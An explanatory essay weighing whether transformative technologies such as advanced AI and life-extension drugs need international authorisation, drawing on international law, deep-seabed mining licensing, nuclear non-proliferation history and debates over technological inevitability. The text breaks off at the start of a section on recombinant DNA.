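# Do transformative technologies need global permission, or do they advance through many separate decisions?

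## What does it mean for a technology to need permission?

A transformative technology is one that could change how most people live, or how long they live, at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the example people now think of first. Another is life extension, medical treatment that slows or reverses ageing so that people live longer in good health. People disagree about who should decide whether such technologies go ahead. Some think they should wait for global authorisation, meaning approval from an international body or from states acting under a common treaty. Others think they do and should advance through decentralised action, meaning the separate choices of people, companies, institutions and states.

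Authorisation here means a decision that the law requires before an activity can begin, made by a body with the power to refuse. Many people without that power can still obstruct a project.

If a company wanted to train an AI model much stronger than any it had built before, its board could stop it, and so in practice could the investors paying for the training or the firm renting out the data centre. No international body could veto the training, and in the United States no federal agency has to approve it beforehand. In the European Union, the AI Act requires a company that intends to offer a general-purpose model there to notify the European Commission once the training compute (the computing power used in training) passes a set threshold. The Commission can act against a model on the European market, but the company does not need its consent to start training.

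If a team is about to give volunteers a drug that may slow ageing, a national medicines regulator can block the trial, an ethics committee can refuse it, the hospital can decline to host it, and any volunteer can refuse to take part. Again, no international body has a veto, but the list of people who can stop the work is longer and more official, even though the trial might involve only a few hundred people.

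Whether a technology needs permission can mean four things: whether the law requires permission, whether developers in fact wait for it, whether waiting leads to better results, and whether anyone has a right to a say regardless of the results. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An AI company may be legally free to start a training run tomorrow even if starting is unwise. Half an industry can ignore a licence the law requires, and an industry can hold back for years without any law because its insurers are nervous. Someone might expect a world vote on ageing drugs to go badly and still believe that people are entitled to the vote.

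These questions also require different evidence. Statutes and treaties establish what the law requires, and the historical record shows whether developers waited for permission. Whether waiting helped is harder to establish, because we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Who has a right to a say is a moral question that history can't answer. People often confuse these questions, for example by arguing that nobody should hold a vote on AI because nobody held one on the steam engine. That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the history of the steam engine.

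### From no rule to a joint project

Between complete freedom and a world veto there are several intermediate arrangements, and real activities fall under each of them.

- No rule: anyone may write and publish an ordinary spreadsheet program without telling an official.
- Notification: the developer has to tell an authority and may then carry on, as with the AI Act's notice to the Commission.
- National licence: in the United States nobody may run a commercial nuclear power station without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
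- Mutual recognition of national licences: under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, member states accept the airworthiness certificate that an aircraft's home country issues, provided that country's requirements meet an agreed international minimum.
- International licence: under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority.
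- A single joint body: states do the work together, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Only the licences involve authorisation in the strict sense. Notification warns an authority and may give it time to look for another power it can use. A joint body is different again. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains that countries collaborated on CERN and the ITER fusion reactor because of the cost, since probably no single country would have found either worth building alone. But CERN does not prevent anyone else from building a collider. A joint project restrains its members only if they also promise not to do the same work at home.

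People have proposed nearly everything on this list for AI. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* catalogues ideas including temporary and permanent pauses, licensing regimes, international research hubs, and new bilateral and multilateral agreements.

International permission is also weaker than national permission because it binds only the states that accept it. A state can fine or jail people who ignore its licences. Barrett points out in the task force chapter that no world government can punish states this way, so international arrangements depend on countries choosing to take part. Even the World Health Organization's regulations, which bind member states by default, allow a state to opt out by explicitly rejecting them. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention.

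### Prior approval and liability

A licence is one form of prior approval, which requires people to show that an activity is acceptable before they start it. The main alternative is liability, which lets anyone start without approval but makes them pay for any harm they cause. Much of the disagreement between the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation is about which should be the default. The precautionary principle means restricting a seriously dangerous activity before anyone has proved the harm, while permissionless innovation means allowing new technologies and dealing with problems as they appear.

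Both rules respond to externalities, which are effects on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a project brings its developer a gain *b* at a cost *c*, and brings outsiders an expected harm *h*. The developer goes ahead if *b* > *c*, but if nobody else gains, the project benefits the world as a whole only if *b* > *c* + *h*. Liability is meant to close this gap by making the developer pay for *h*. Prior approval gives the decision to someone whose job is to take *h* into account. Externalities can also be good, in which case developers may do too little. The inventor of a cure, for example, captures only part of its value, and may give up on a project whose total benefits exceed its costs.

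*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI companies. A company that makes its model safer pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits, including competitors that did nothing. Companies and states therefore have a reason to rely on others' safety work, and together they do less of it than they would all want.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors to consider in judging when each rule works: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm it did, how likely it is that nobody would sue, and how much each system costs to administer.

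For the AI company, the factors on that list conflict. Its engineers know more about the model than any official does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost many times what the company is worth, and the victims might never establish whose model was to blame. Both of these favour prior approval. Because the company can't lose more than everything it has, liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster costing ten times its worth than one that would just bankrupt it.

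The drug is different because its maker can probably pay for injuries to a few hundred volunteers, and the volunteers know who gave it to them. Slow harms are harder to prove, though. If a patient dies at 75, her family will struggle to show that she would otherwise have reached 80. Patients also cannot test a drug at home, whereas a regulator can insist on trials. This helps explain why governments license medicines so heavily even though the effects fall mostly on the person who takes them. Licensing mainly makes up for what patients cannot find out for themselves, and to a lesser extent protects outsiders.

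In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because each partly makes up for the other's failures. Regulators misjudge risks because they lack knowledge, and liability deters too little because some people who cause harm are never sued or cannot pay.

### Who has to act, and who has to hold back

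How widely permission is needed depends on how many actors it takes to produce or prevent a result. Barrett's work on global public goods is the standard way to work this out. A global public good, such as a stable climate, is a benefit that no country can be excluded from and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others.

Some of these goods need only a single best effort. AI Impacts (2016) gives the example of defence against a large asteroid, which one country or coalition could deflect to save everyone. Polio vaccines are another example. Barrett recounts in the task force chapter that an American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research, and the whole world has used the results. According to Barrett, the country that gains most from such a good will probably supply it alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. If only the combined benefits of all countries exceed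 the cost, they have to fund it jointly, which is how CERN was funded.

Weakest-link goods are the reverse, because the country that does least decides the result. Smallpox had to disappear from every country or it would come back. Eradication nearly failed even though, by the figures in the same chapter, it cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year.

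With aggregate effort, the total matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and a country that cuts its emissions gets only a small share of the benefit, so each country cuts too little. Treaties can change that incentive. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, contrasts the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate, which bound 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 free to benefit without cutting their own emissions. Anomaly fairly adds that substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were also much cheaper than substitutes for fossil fuels.

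The last class is mutual restraint, which Barrett describes in the book as "agreeing what states ought not to do". AI Impacts gives nuclear non-proliferation as the example. Mutual restraint doesn't require anyone to build anything, but it does require everyone to refrain, including those who would gain by acting.

Knowing how to make a drug that slows ageing is a single-best-effort good, since one successful team is enough for everyone. If the trial goes wrong, the harm falls on volunteers who agreed to take part. A country that dislikes the drug can ban it at home, or wait to see what happens to its neighbours, without a treaty. Cheap life extension would have wider effects, such as on pensions and how long people keep senior jobs. But those effects depend on how many people take the drug, and they would build up over decades, giving each state time to adjust its own rules.

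Suppose instead that the AI company's model could cause a disaster far beyond the company's own country. Other countries could not protect themselves by banning the model at home. Avoiding the disaster would take restraint from everyone, because nine careful companies give no protection against a reckless tenth. In the task force chapter, Barrett describes the same structure in bioterrorism. A pathogen released in one country threatens all of them, yet each country gets only a fraction of the benefit from its own prevention and cannot count on the others. He expects countries to underspend on prevention and to spend instead on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

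AI is awkward because it belongs to both classes. A single team can produce its benefits through its best effort or cause its worst harms through carelessness. Even safety research has this problem. One laboratory's good idea could protect everyone, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it freely may also spread the danger.

Whether one actor can impose a technology on everyone is also a matter of degree. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it looks cheap enough for a country to do alone, and SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* accepts that one could do so without consulting anybody. But only a small set of countries could do it on a scale that substantially changed the climate, and cooperation is easier to sustain among a few countries than among many. Barrett argues that cooperation holds when the threat to punish a defector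 is both severe and credible. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one of them cheats, the other loses little by going back to polluting, so the threat is credible. Among a hundred countries, undoing everyone's progress to punish one cheat mostly hurts the punishers. Whether restraint in AI could last therefore depends heavily on how many companies and states can train the most powerful models.

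It is also hard to decide what counts as an effect on others. Barrett's book treats international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objects that nobody knows how many people have an informed opinion on these techniques, and that the medical pessimism behind the bans may become outdated. He also disputes Barrett's argument that protecting human rights is a global public good because violations distress people elsewhere. If the harm were the distress of knowing, Anomaly argues, covering up a massacre would also be a public good, and at lower cost than preventing it. This is a strong objection. Some people find the thought of others living to 150 repugnant, and if repugnance alone counted as an externality, almost any new medical treatment would be a matter for the whole world.

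### Deciding early or deciding late

Permission has to come at some particular time, and there may be no good time for it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that, by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it and resist control.

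Timing is a problem for both prior approval and liability. Prior approval requires regulators to judge a technology when they know least about it. Liability applies only after harm appears, and by then much of the economy may depend on the technology that caused it.

Collingridge still thought some control was possible. Later writers on responsible innovation have adopted his advice to keep mistakes correctable, but Genus and Stirling complain that these writers undervalue his other remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small units to a few enormous ones, and to choose designs that still perform tolerably after an error. He also thought people could avoid some big mistakes by studying earlier decisions of the same kind, even when they knew little about the new technology.

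Drug trials already keep mistakes correctable to some extent. A few volunteers take the drug first, then more, and the team can stop at any stage, although in trials of ageing drugs the most important result may take decades to arrive. An AI developer can also go in steps, training a somewhat larger model and testing it before starting on the next. But mistakes are harder to correct with AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and nobody can recall copies of the model once other people have them.

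## Which technologies does an international body have to approve today?

Very few technologies need an international body's approval today. The clearest example of one that does is deep-seabed mining, which the United States is now preparing to license on its own. Almost everything else is approved by national authorities or needs no approval. Nuclear inspectors check what states do with their uranium but do not license reactors. Medicines regulators are national or at most regional. The international licensing bodies that people have proposed for AI do not exist.

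### What no rule forbids

The judgment usually cited for a state's freedom to act without permission concerns a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* cut a Turkish coal ship in two on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

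In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), sided with Turkey on the casting vote of the court's president. The judges reasoned that states make international law by consenting to it, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers call this the Lotus principle, which Kolb (2025) describes as a general freedom to act wherever international law imposes no obligation.

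Serdy (2026) reports near-universal disapproval of the judgment as its centenary approaches, and three later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea. But Serdy, a former government official, defends the decision and thinks that states take this consent-based view of the law "98% of the time". He also says that people often read too much into it, because the absence of a ban on an activity does not give a state a right that cancels its other duties. For example, no rule forbids a country to host an enormous AI training run, but if the model then damaged other countries, the host could not defend itself against a claim for the damage by pointing to the lack of a ban on training.

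### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The main duty of that kind concerns serious harm across borders. It goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that cause serious and clearly proven harm to a neighbour through fumes. They made Canada pay compensation and limited the smelter's emissions, but the smelter kept running.

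A later dispute shows more precisely what the duty requires. The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty obliged each country to notify the other and negotiate before building anything that might harm the river. According to Payne's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills in 2005 over Argentina's strenuous objections, and the mill opened two years later. The ICJ's summary, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), records that Uruguay had broken its duty to cooperate while planning the mills, but that letting this one open had not broken its duty to protect the river.

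Uruguay should not have built while negotiations lasted. Once they failed, it could build at its own risk, because the treaty gave Argentina no veto. The judges awarded Argentina no compensation, only a finding that Uruguay had broken the rules. They also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment whenever an industrial project might do significant harm across a border. They left each state to decide what its assessments must contain.

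The ICJ restated the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state must do what it reasonably can to prevent significant environmental harm, but it does not break the duty merely because harm occurs. It has to take suitable measures, assess the risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate, but the duty does not require it to obtain anyone's consent. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care it must take. For the climate, the court called the standard "stringent", and it rejected the argument that the duty covers only direct damage by one country to another. The duty is customary law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as binding, so it applies even to countries that have joined no climate treaty.

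All this concerns the environment. A claim about a dangerous AI model would probably have to rest on a broader principle, such as the one from the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Albania had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and the court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. No international court has applied that principle to an AI model. If one did, the government concerned, like Uruguay, would probably have to investigate and consult but could still make the final decision.

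The newest ocean treaty, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, has been in force since January 2026. It requires impact assessments for many activities on the high seas, but here too the state in charge of the activity then makes the final decision on whether it goes ahead.

### How the Seabed Authority grants permission

Under the Law of the Sea convention, the International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, decides who may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The convention makes this seabed the "common heritage" of humankind, and no state may claim any of it.

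To apply, a company needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for making it follow the rules. To explore for nodules, the lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese on the ocean floor, the company normally also has to identify enough seabed for two mining operations. The Authority reserves half of it for developing countries and for the Enterprise, its planned mining arm.

The application then goes to a Legal and Technical Commission of 41 members, and after that to a Council of 36 states. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes how the Council's seats are divided among interests, including large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, large exporters and developing countries. A 1994 agreement limits the Council's freedom to refuse. Once the commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless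 two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council fails to decide in time, the plan passes.

A company gets an exploration contract, usually for fifteen years, with the exclusive right to survey an area and test equipment there. GEO365 notes that these contracts allow a production test but not commercial production. Commercial mining needs a different contract, and the Council has not finished the rules for it. In July 2026 delegates were working through the third version of a consolidated draft, while 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Many exploration companies have spent far less than they projected, and they blame the missing rules.

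The 1994 agreement was meant to stop members from blocking mining by never finishing the rules. If a state's company intends to apply for a contract, the state can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. After that, the Council must consider an application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made that demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023. Yet no company had applied to the Authority for a mining contract by October 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), and commercial-scale seabed mining had not begun anywhere. The Authority has therefore gone more than thirty years without approving or refusing commercial mining.

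### The United States goes its own way

The United States stayed out of the convention partly because of concerns about its chapter on seabed mining. A US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, puts a federal agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), in charge of licensing American companies to explore and mine in international waters. Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* explains that Congress passed the Act during the treaty negotiations, expecting the country to join eventually. In July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* still listed only two exploration licences, both issued in 1984 and now held by Lockheed Martin, and no permit for commercial mining.

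In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to the United States for permission to mine the seabed. The following month President Trump signed an executive order to promote seabed mining, and in January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to combine the reviews for exploration licences and commercial permits. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* (2026) reports that on 28 April the agency found the company's application for a licence and a permit fully compliant, which allowed the review to continue.

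By late September NOAA had also certified an exploration application from the company. Conservation groups sued, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their complaint that the agency had not let the public see the relevant studies. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). By early December there was no report of a decision.

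The United States did not need an international body's approval for the seabed leases it awarded in November, because they are in federal waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres.

The American claims in international waters are concentrated in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. According to The Maritime Executive, the areas that companies have applied for or received from the United States there equal about half of what the Authority has designated for mining activities. Most of the applications came within eighteen months, whereas the Authority has been issuing licences for 25 years. Some of the claims overlap areas the Authority has already contracted to other companies, and about 80,000 square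 kilometres overlap its reserved areas.

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States in effect relies on the Lotus principle, arguing that a treaty does not bind a country that has not joined it and that no other rule forbids the mining. Opponents reply that the common-heritage rule has such wide support that it has become customary law and binds everyone. The United States can answer that a custom does not bind a state that objected to it from the start.

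No court has settled whether a country outside the convention breaks the law by acting alone on the seabed. At the July 2026 meeting, China suggested asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an opinion, but members could not agree to request one.

The Authority has more power over its own members. The Metals Company is based in Canada, and Nauru and Tonga sponsor the subsidiaries that explore under the Authority's contracts. All three countries belong to the convention, which requires them to ensure that companies they control follow its rules. Members are also not supposed to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes outside the system, which could make those minerals harder to sell.

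So far this has had little effect. In January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors about possible breaches, and the two subsidiaries responded by taking the Authority to the Chamber. In July the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract even though, as Greenpeace complained, data gathered under it had gone into the American application. Many members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Even so, the company can keep its international contract while asking the United States for permission to mine.

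### Space, radio and the ocean

In space, states have agreed on common rules but kept the licensing for themselves. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do there. A company launching a satellite from Florida needs American licences, and no foreign government can veto the launch. Other countries are entitled to consultation if a project might seriously interfere with their own, and to compensation if it causes them damage. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

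The Moon Agreement of 1979 is, on paper, a stronger arrangement for space. It makes the Moon's resources common heritage, like those of the seabed, and commits its members to set up an international regime when mining them is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

Two satellites using the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other, so governments file their operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Later filers generally have to coordinate with earlier ones, and the union then records the agreed use in a master register. A filing lapses if nobody brings the system into use within seven years. The union cannot stop a launch or fine an operator. A state may use a frequency in breach of the ordinary rules, provided it causes no harmful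 interference and claims no protection from interference by others. Most operators still want to be in the register because it entitles them to that protection.

The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, comes closest to controlling a technology meant to change the planet. In 2013 its members adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the ocean, usually to counter climate change. One method is ocean fertilisation, such as adding iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The amendment would ban this except for legitimate research, which would need a permit from a national authority. But it takes effect only once two-thirds of the members accept it, and then only for those that have. More than a decade later, only a handful of the fifty-odd members had accepted it, so it was still not in force.

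### When states accept such a body

The seabed was unusually easy to put under an international body because nobody owned it and there was no mining industry to close down. Even so, most rich countries stayed out until the 1994 agreement changed the mining terms to meet their objections. The serious challenge came when a company thought it was ready to mine and the United States wanted the metals.

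It also helps if the permission is worth something to the applicant. A mining company needs an exclusive claim that its rivals will respect before it can raise money for ships and machinery, and a satellite operator needs a clear frequency. Their own governments cannot fully guarantee either. The geoengineering amendment gives researchers nothing comparable, which may be one reason so few states have accepted it. An international licence to train an AI model or test an ageing drug would have the same weakness, since one developer's training run does not interfere with another's, so states would have to want the restriction for its own sake. These are only a few cases, though, and the Moon Agreement suggests that even a valuable claim may not persuade the countries best placed to act alone.

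Customary law requires every country, including one that stays out, to take care, assess the risks and consult its neighbours. Any further pressure on a country that stays out depends on how much its companies need the countries that joined. If The Metals Company gets its American permit, it will still need lenders, ships, refineries and buyers, and some of those may be in countries that consider the permit worthless. Investors seem to think it can find them. The Authority's members are still keeping a place for the United States. They elected Italy to a new term on the Council in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

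## Have past technologies waited for collective permission?

Some people believe that technologies arrive whatever anyone decides. If they are right, it hardly matters that so few technologies need an international body's approval, because a vote could change who builds a technology first but not whether it gets built. They often point out that many inventions have had more than one inventor. For example, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design.

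In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in which people had independently made the same invention or discovery. Kevin Kelly writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that they found these cases by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

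### Would they arrive anyway?

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) generalizes this idea into what he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or if people could develop a technology but never did.

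The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. It has no deadline, so even a very long period of restraint could not refute it. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. A government deciding whether to allow a technology in the next ten years learns very little from the conjecture.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, and the essay also recruits for it. They argue that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" to a first approximation. In their view, inventions must come in a certain order because each rests on earlier ones, and economic incentives ensure that somebody makes each one soon after it becomes possible. By their estimate, the computing power to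 train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They think bans only cause delay. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, and that it would be better to speed it up.

Their evidence includes simultaneous discoveries, but a list of these can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that also counted the ideas only one team had. Structural biologists confidentially register almost every protein model before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Even a generous count puts disputes over who invented something first at about 0.02% of American patent applications.

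Clancy uses the figures for scientific papers to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea that its author dropped. If the chance of that is 3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 2% a year, it is about 67%. A case from the Cold War offers some support for such long waits. A Harvard mathematician spent twenty years stuck on a problem, asking everyone in America who might know the answer, before learning that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

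These averages probably make transformative technologies look more fragile than they are. As Clancy says, ideas that everyone expects to be important are rediscovered more often than others. For example, we would still have had the telephone if Bell had given up. A cure for ageing would also be one of these ideas.

But Bell and Gray were both free to try. Their race suggests that one inventor's decision to stop would have made little difference, so a single company that abstains from a technology may not hold it back either. The race is not evidence of what would have happened if the law had forbidden both men to work on telephones, or if every investor had refused to fund them.

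Barnett and his co-authors also argue that isolated societies end up with the same inventions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a civilisation with irrigation, street grids, currency, a monarch and a professional army. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, replies in *No True Scotland* that this sort of argument is circular if we count a society as a civilisation only when it has a certain set of technologies. Cahokia, on the Mississippi, became a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing.

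Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is failed bans. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and within about five years the software had spread around the world. They accept that many countries have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are the fairer test, since nothing else could replace them. They call human cloning a "genuine counterexample", but say it would take decades or longer to give any country an advantage.

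The point about substitutes is a good one and explains several of the cases below. Nuclear weapons support the paper's argument less than it suggests, because most governments that started or considered a bomb programme gave it up. The paper also concedes that people can delay a technology or regulate its use. A thirty-year delay matters a great deal to people alive now, whether they are waiting for a medicine or afraid of a weapon.

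The most reasonable position seems to be Clancy's in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, that policy can do a lot to change when technologies arrive, in what order and in what form, but the major ones probably arrive eventually in some form.

### The evidence for restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If penicillin was delayed for eleven years with nobody opposing it, deliberate resistance should be able to delay a technology for longer. Grace lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep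 A. She says American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines for about thirty years, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide.

Maas gives a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because people remember the weapons that states built far better than the ones they cancelled.

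Many of Maas's cases have little to do with permission, though. Conflicts of interest ended work on French hovertrains, and a Soviet committee stopped an early computer network. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the idea that petrol engines were more masculine, but the limits of batteries at the time are a simpler explanation. He says it can be hard to work out why a project stopped.

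Kelly also includes Japan's long retreat from firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. In The Technium, he treats it as one of four examples of a society giving up a technology, and he finds these examples fascinating mainly because they are so rare. Giving up a technology people already use is presumably harder than never adopting it.

The research group AI Impacts has tried to be stricter, looking for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that the researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it has the same flaw as Ogburn and Thomas's list. Nobody has counted the temptations people gave in to, so the project can't show how often restraint succeeds. By late 2023, AI Impacts'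 *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The rest were listed only as "plausible".

The vaccine case is typical of the difficulties. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that if companies had tested covid vaccines by infecting volunteers, the vaccines might have reached the public over a month sooner, which would have prevented many thousands of deaths and been worth billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. Ethics boards stood in the way, partly because people blame a board for approving a trial that goes wrong but seldom for blocking one that would have gone well. The study's main reason for doubt is that it isn't clear Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by being a month earlier, so the companies that had to decide may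 not have been very tempted, despite the enormous benefit to society.

Neither side's list settles how easy restraint is in general, but individual histories can show who made the decision and how long it lasted.

### Nuclear energy

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government asked a small committee how to prevent a nuclear arms race. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report, largely shaped by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, advised against relying on a ban and inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each country meant to do with its plants. The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence from the authority. Any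 national enrichment plant would break the rules, so nobody would have to guess its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that punishment for violators must be certain and that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls.

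Either order would have left one side exposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain, France and China had tested theirs by 1964.

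Governments eventually settled for the inspections that the committee had thought inadequate. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. Five countries that already had the bomb kept it and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. A plant's operator declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

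This works much better for declared plants than for hidden ones. Iraq belonged to the treaty but still ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A protocol agreed in 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The treaty is only one reason the number stayed low. West Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them, and American pressure helped to end programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Export limits also helped. After India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a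 reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main supplier countries coordinated limits on what they would sell.

Each country decided for itself whether to build nuclear power stations. Some built dozens, while Italy banned them. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold, and notes that engineers who build few plants have little chance to learn how to build them cheaply. Local protest and national regulation limited nuclear power far more than any international body did.

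### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment.

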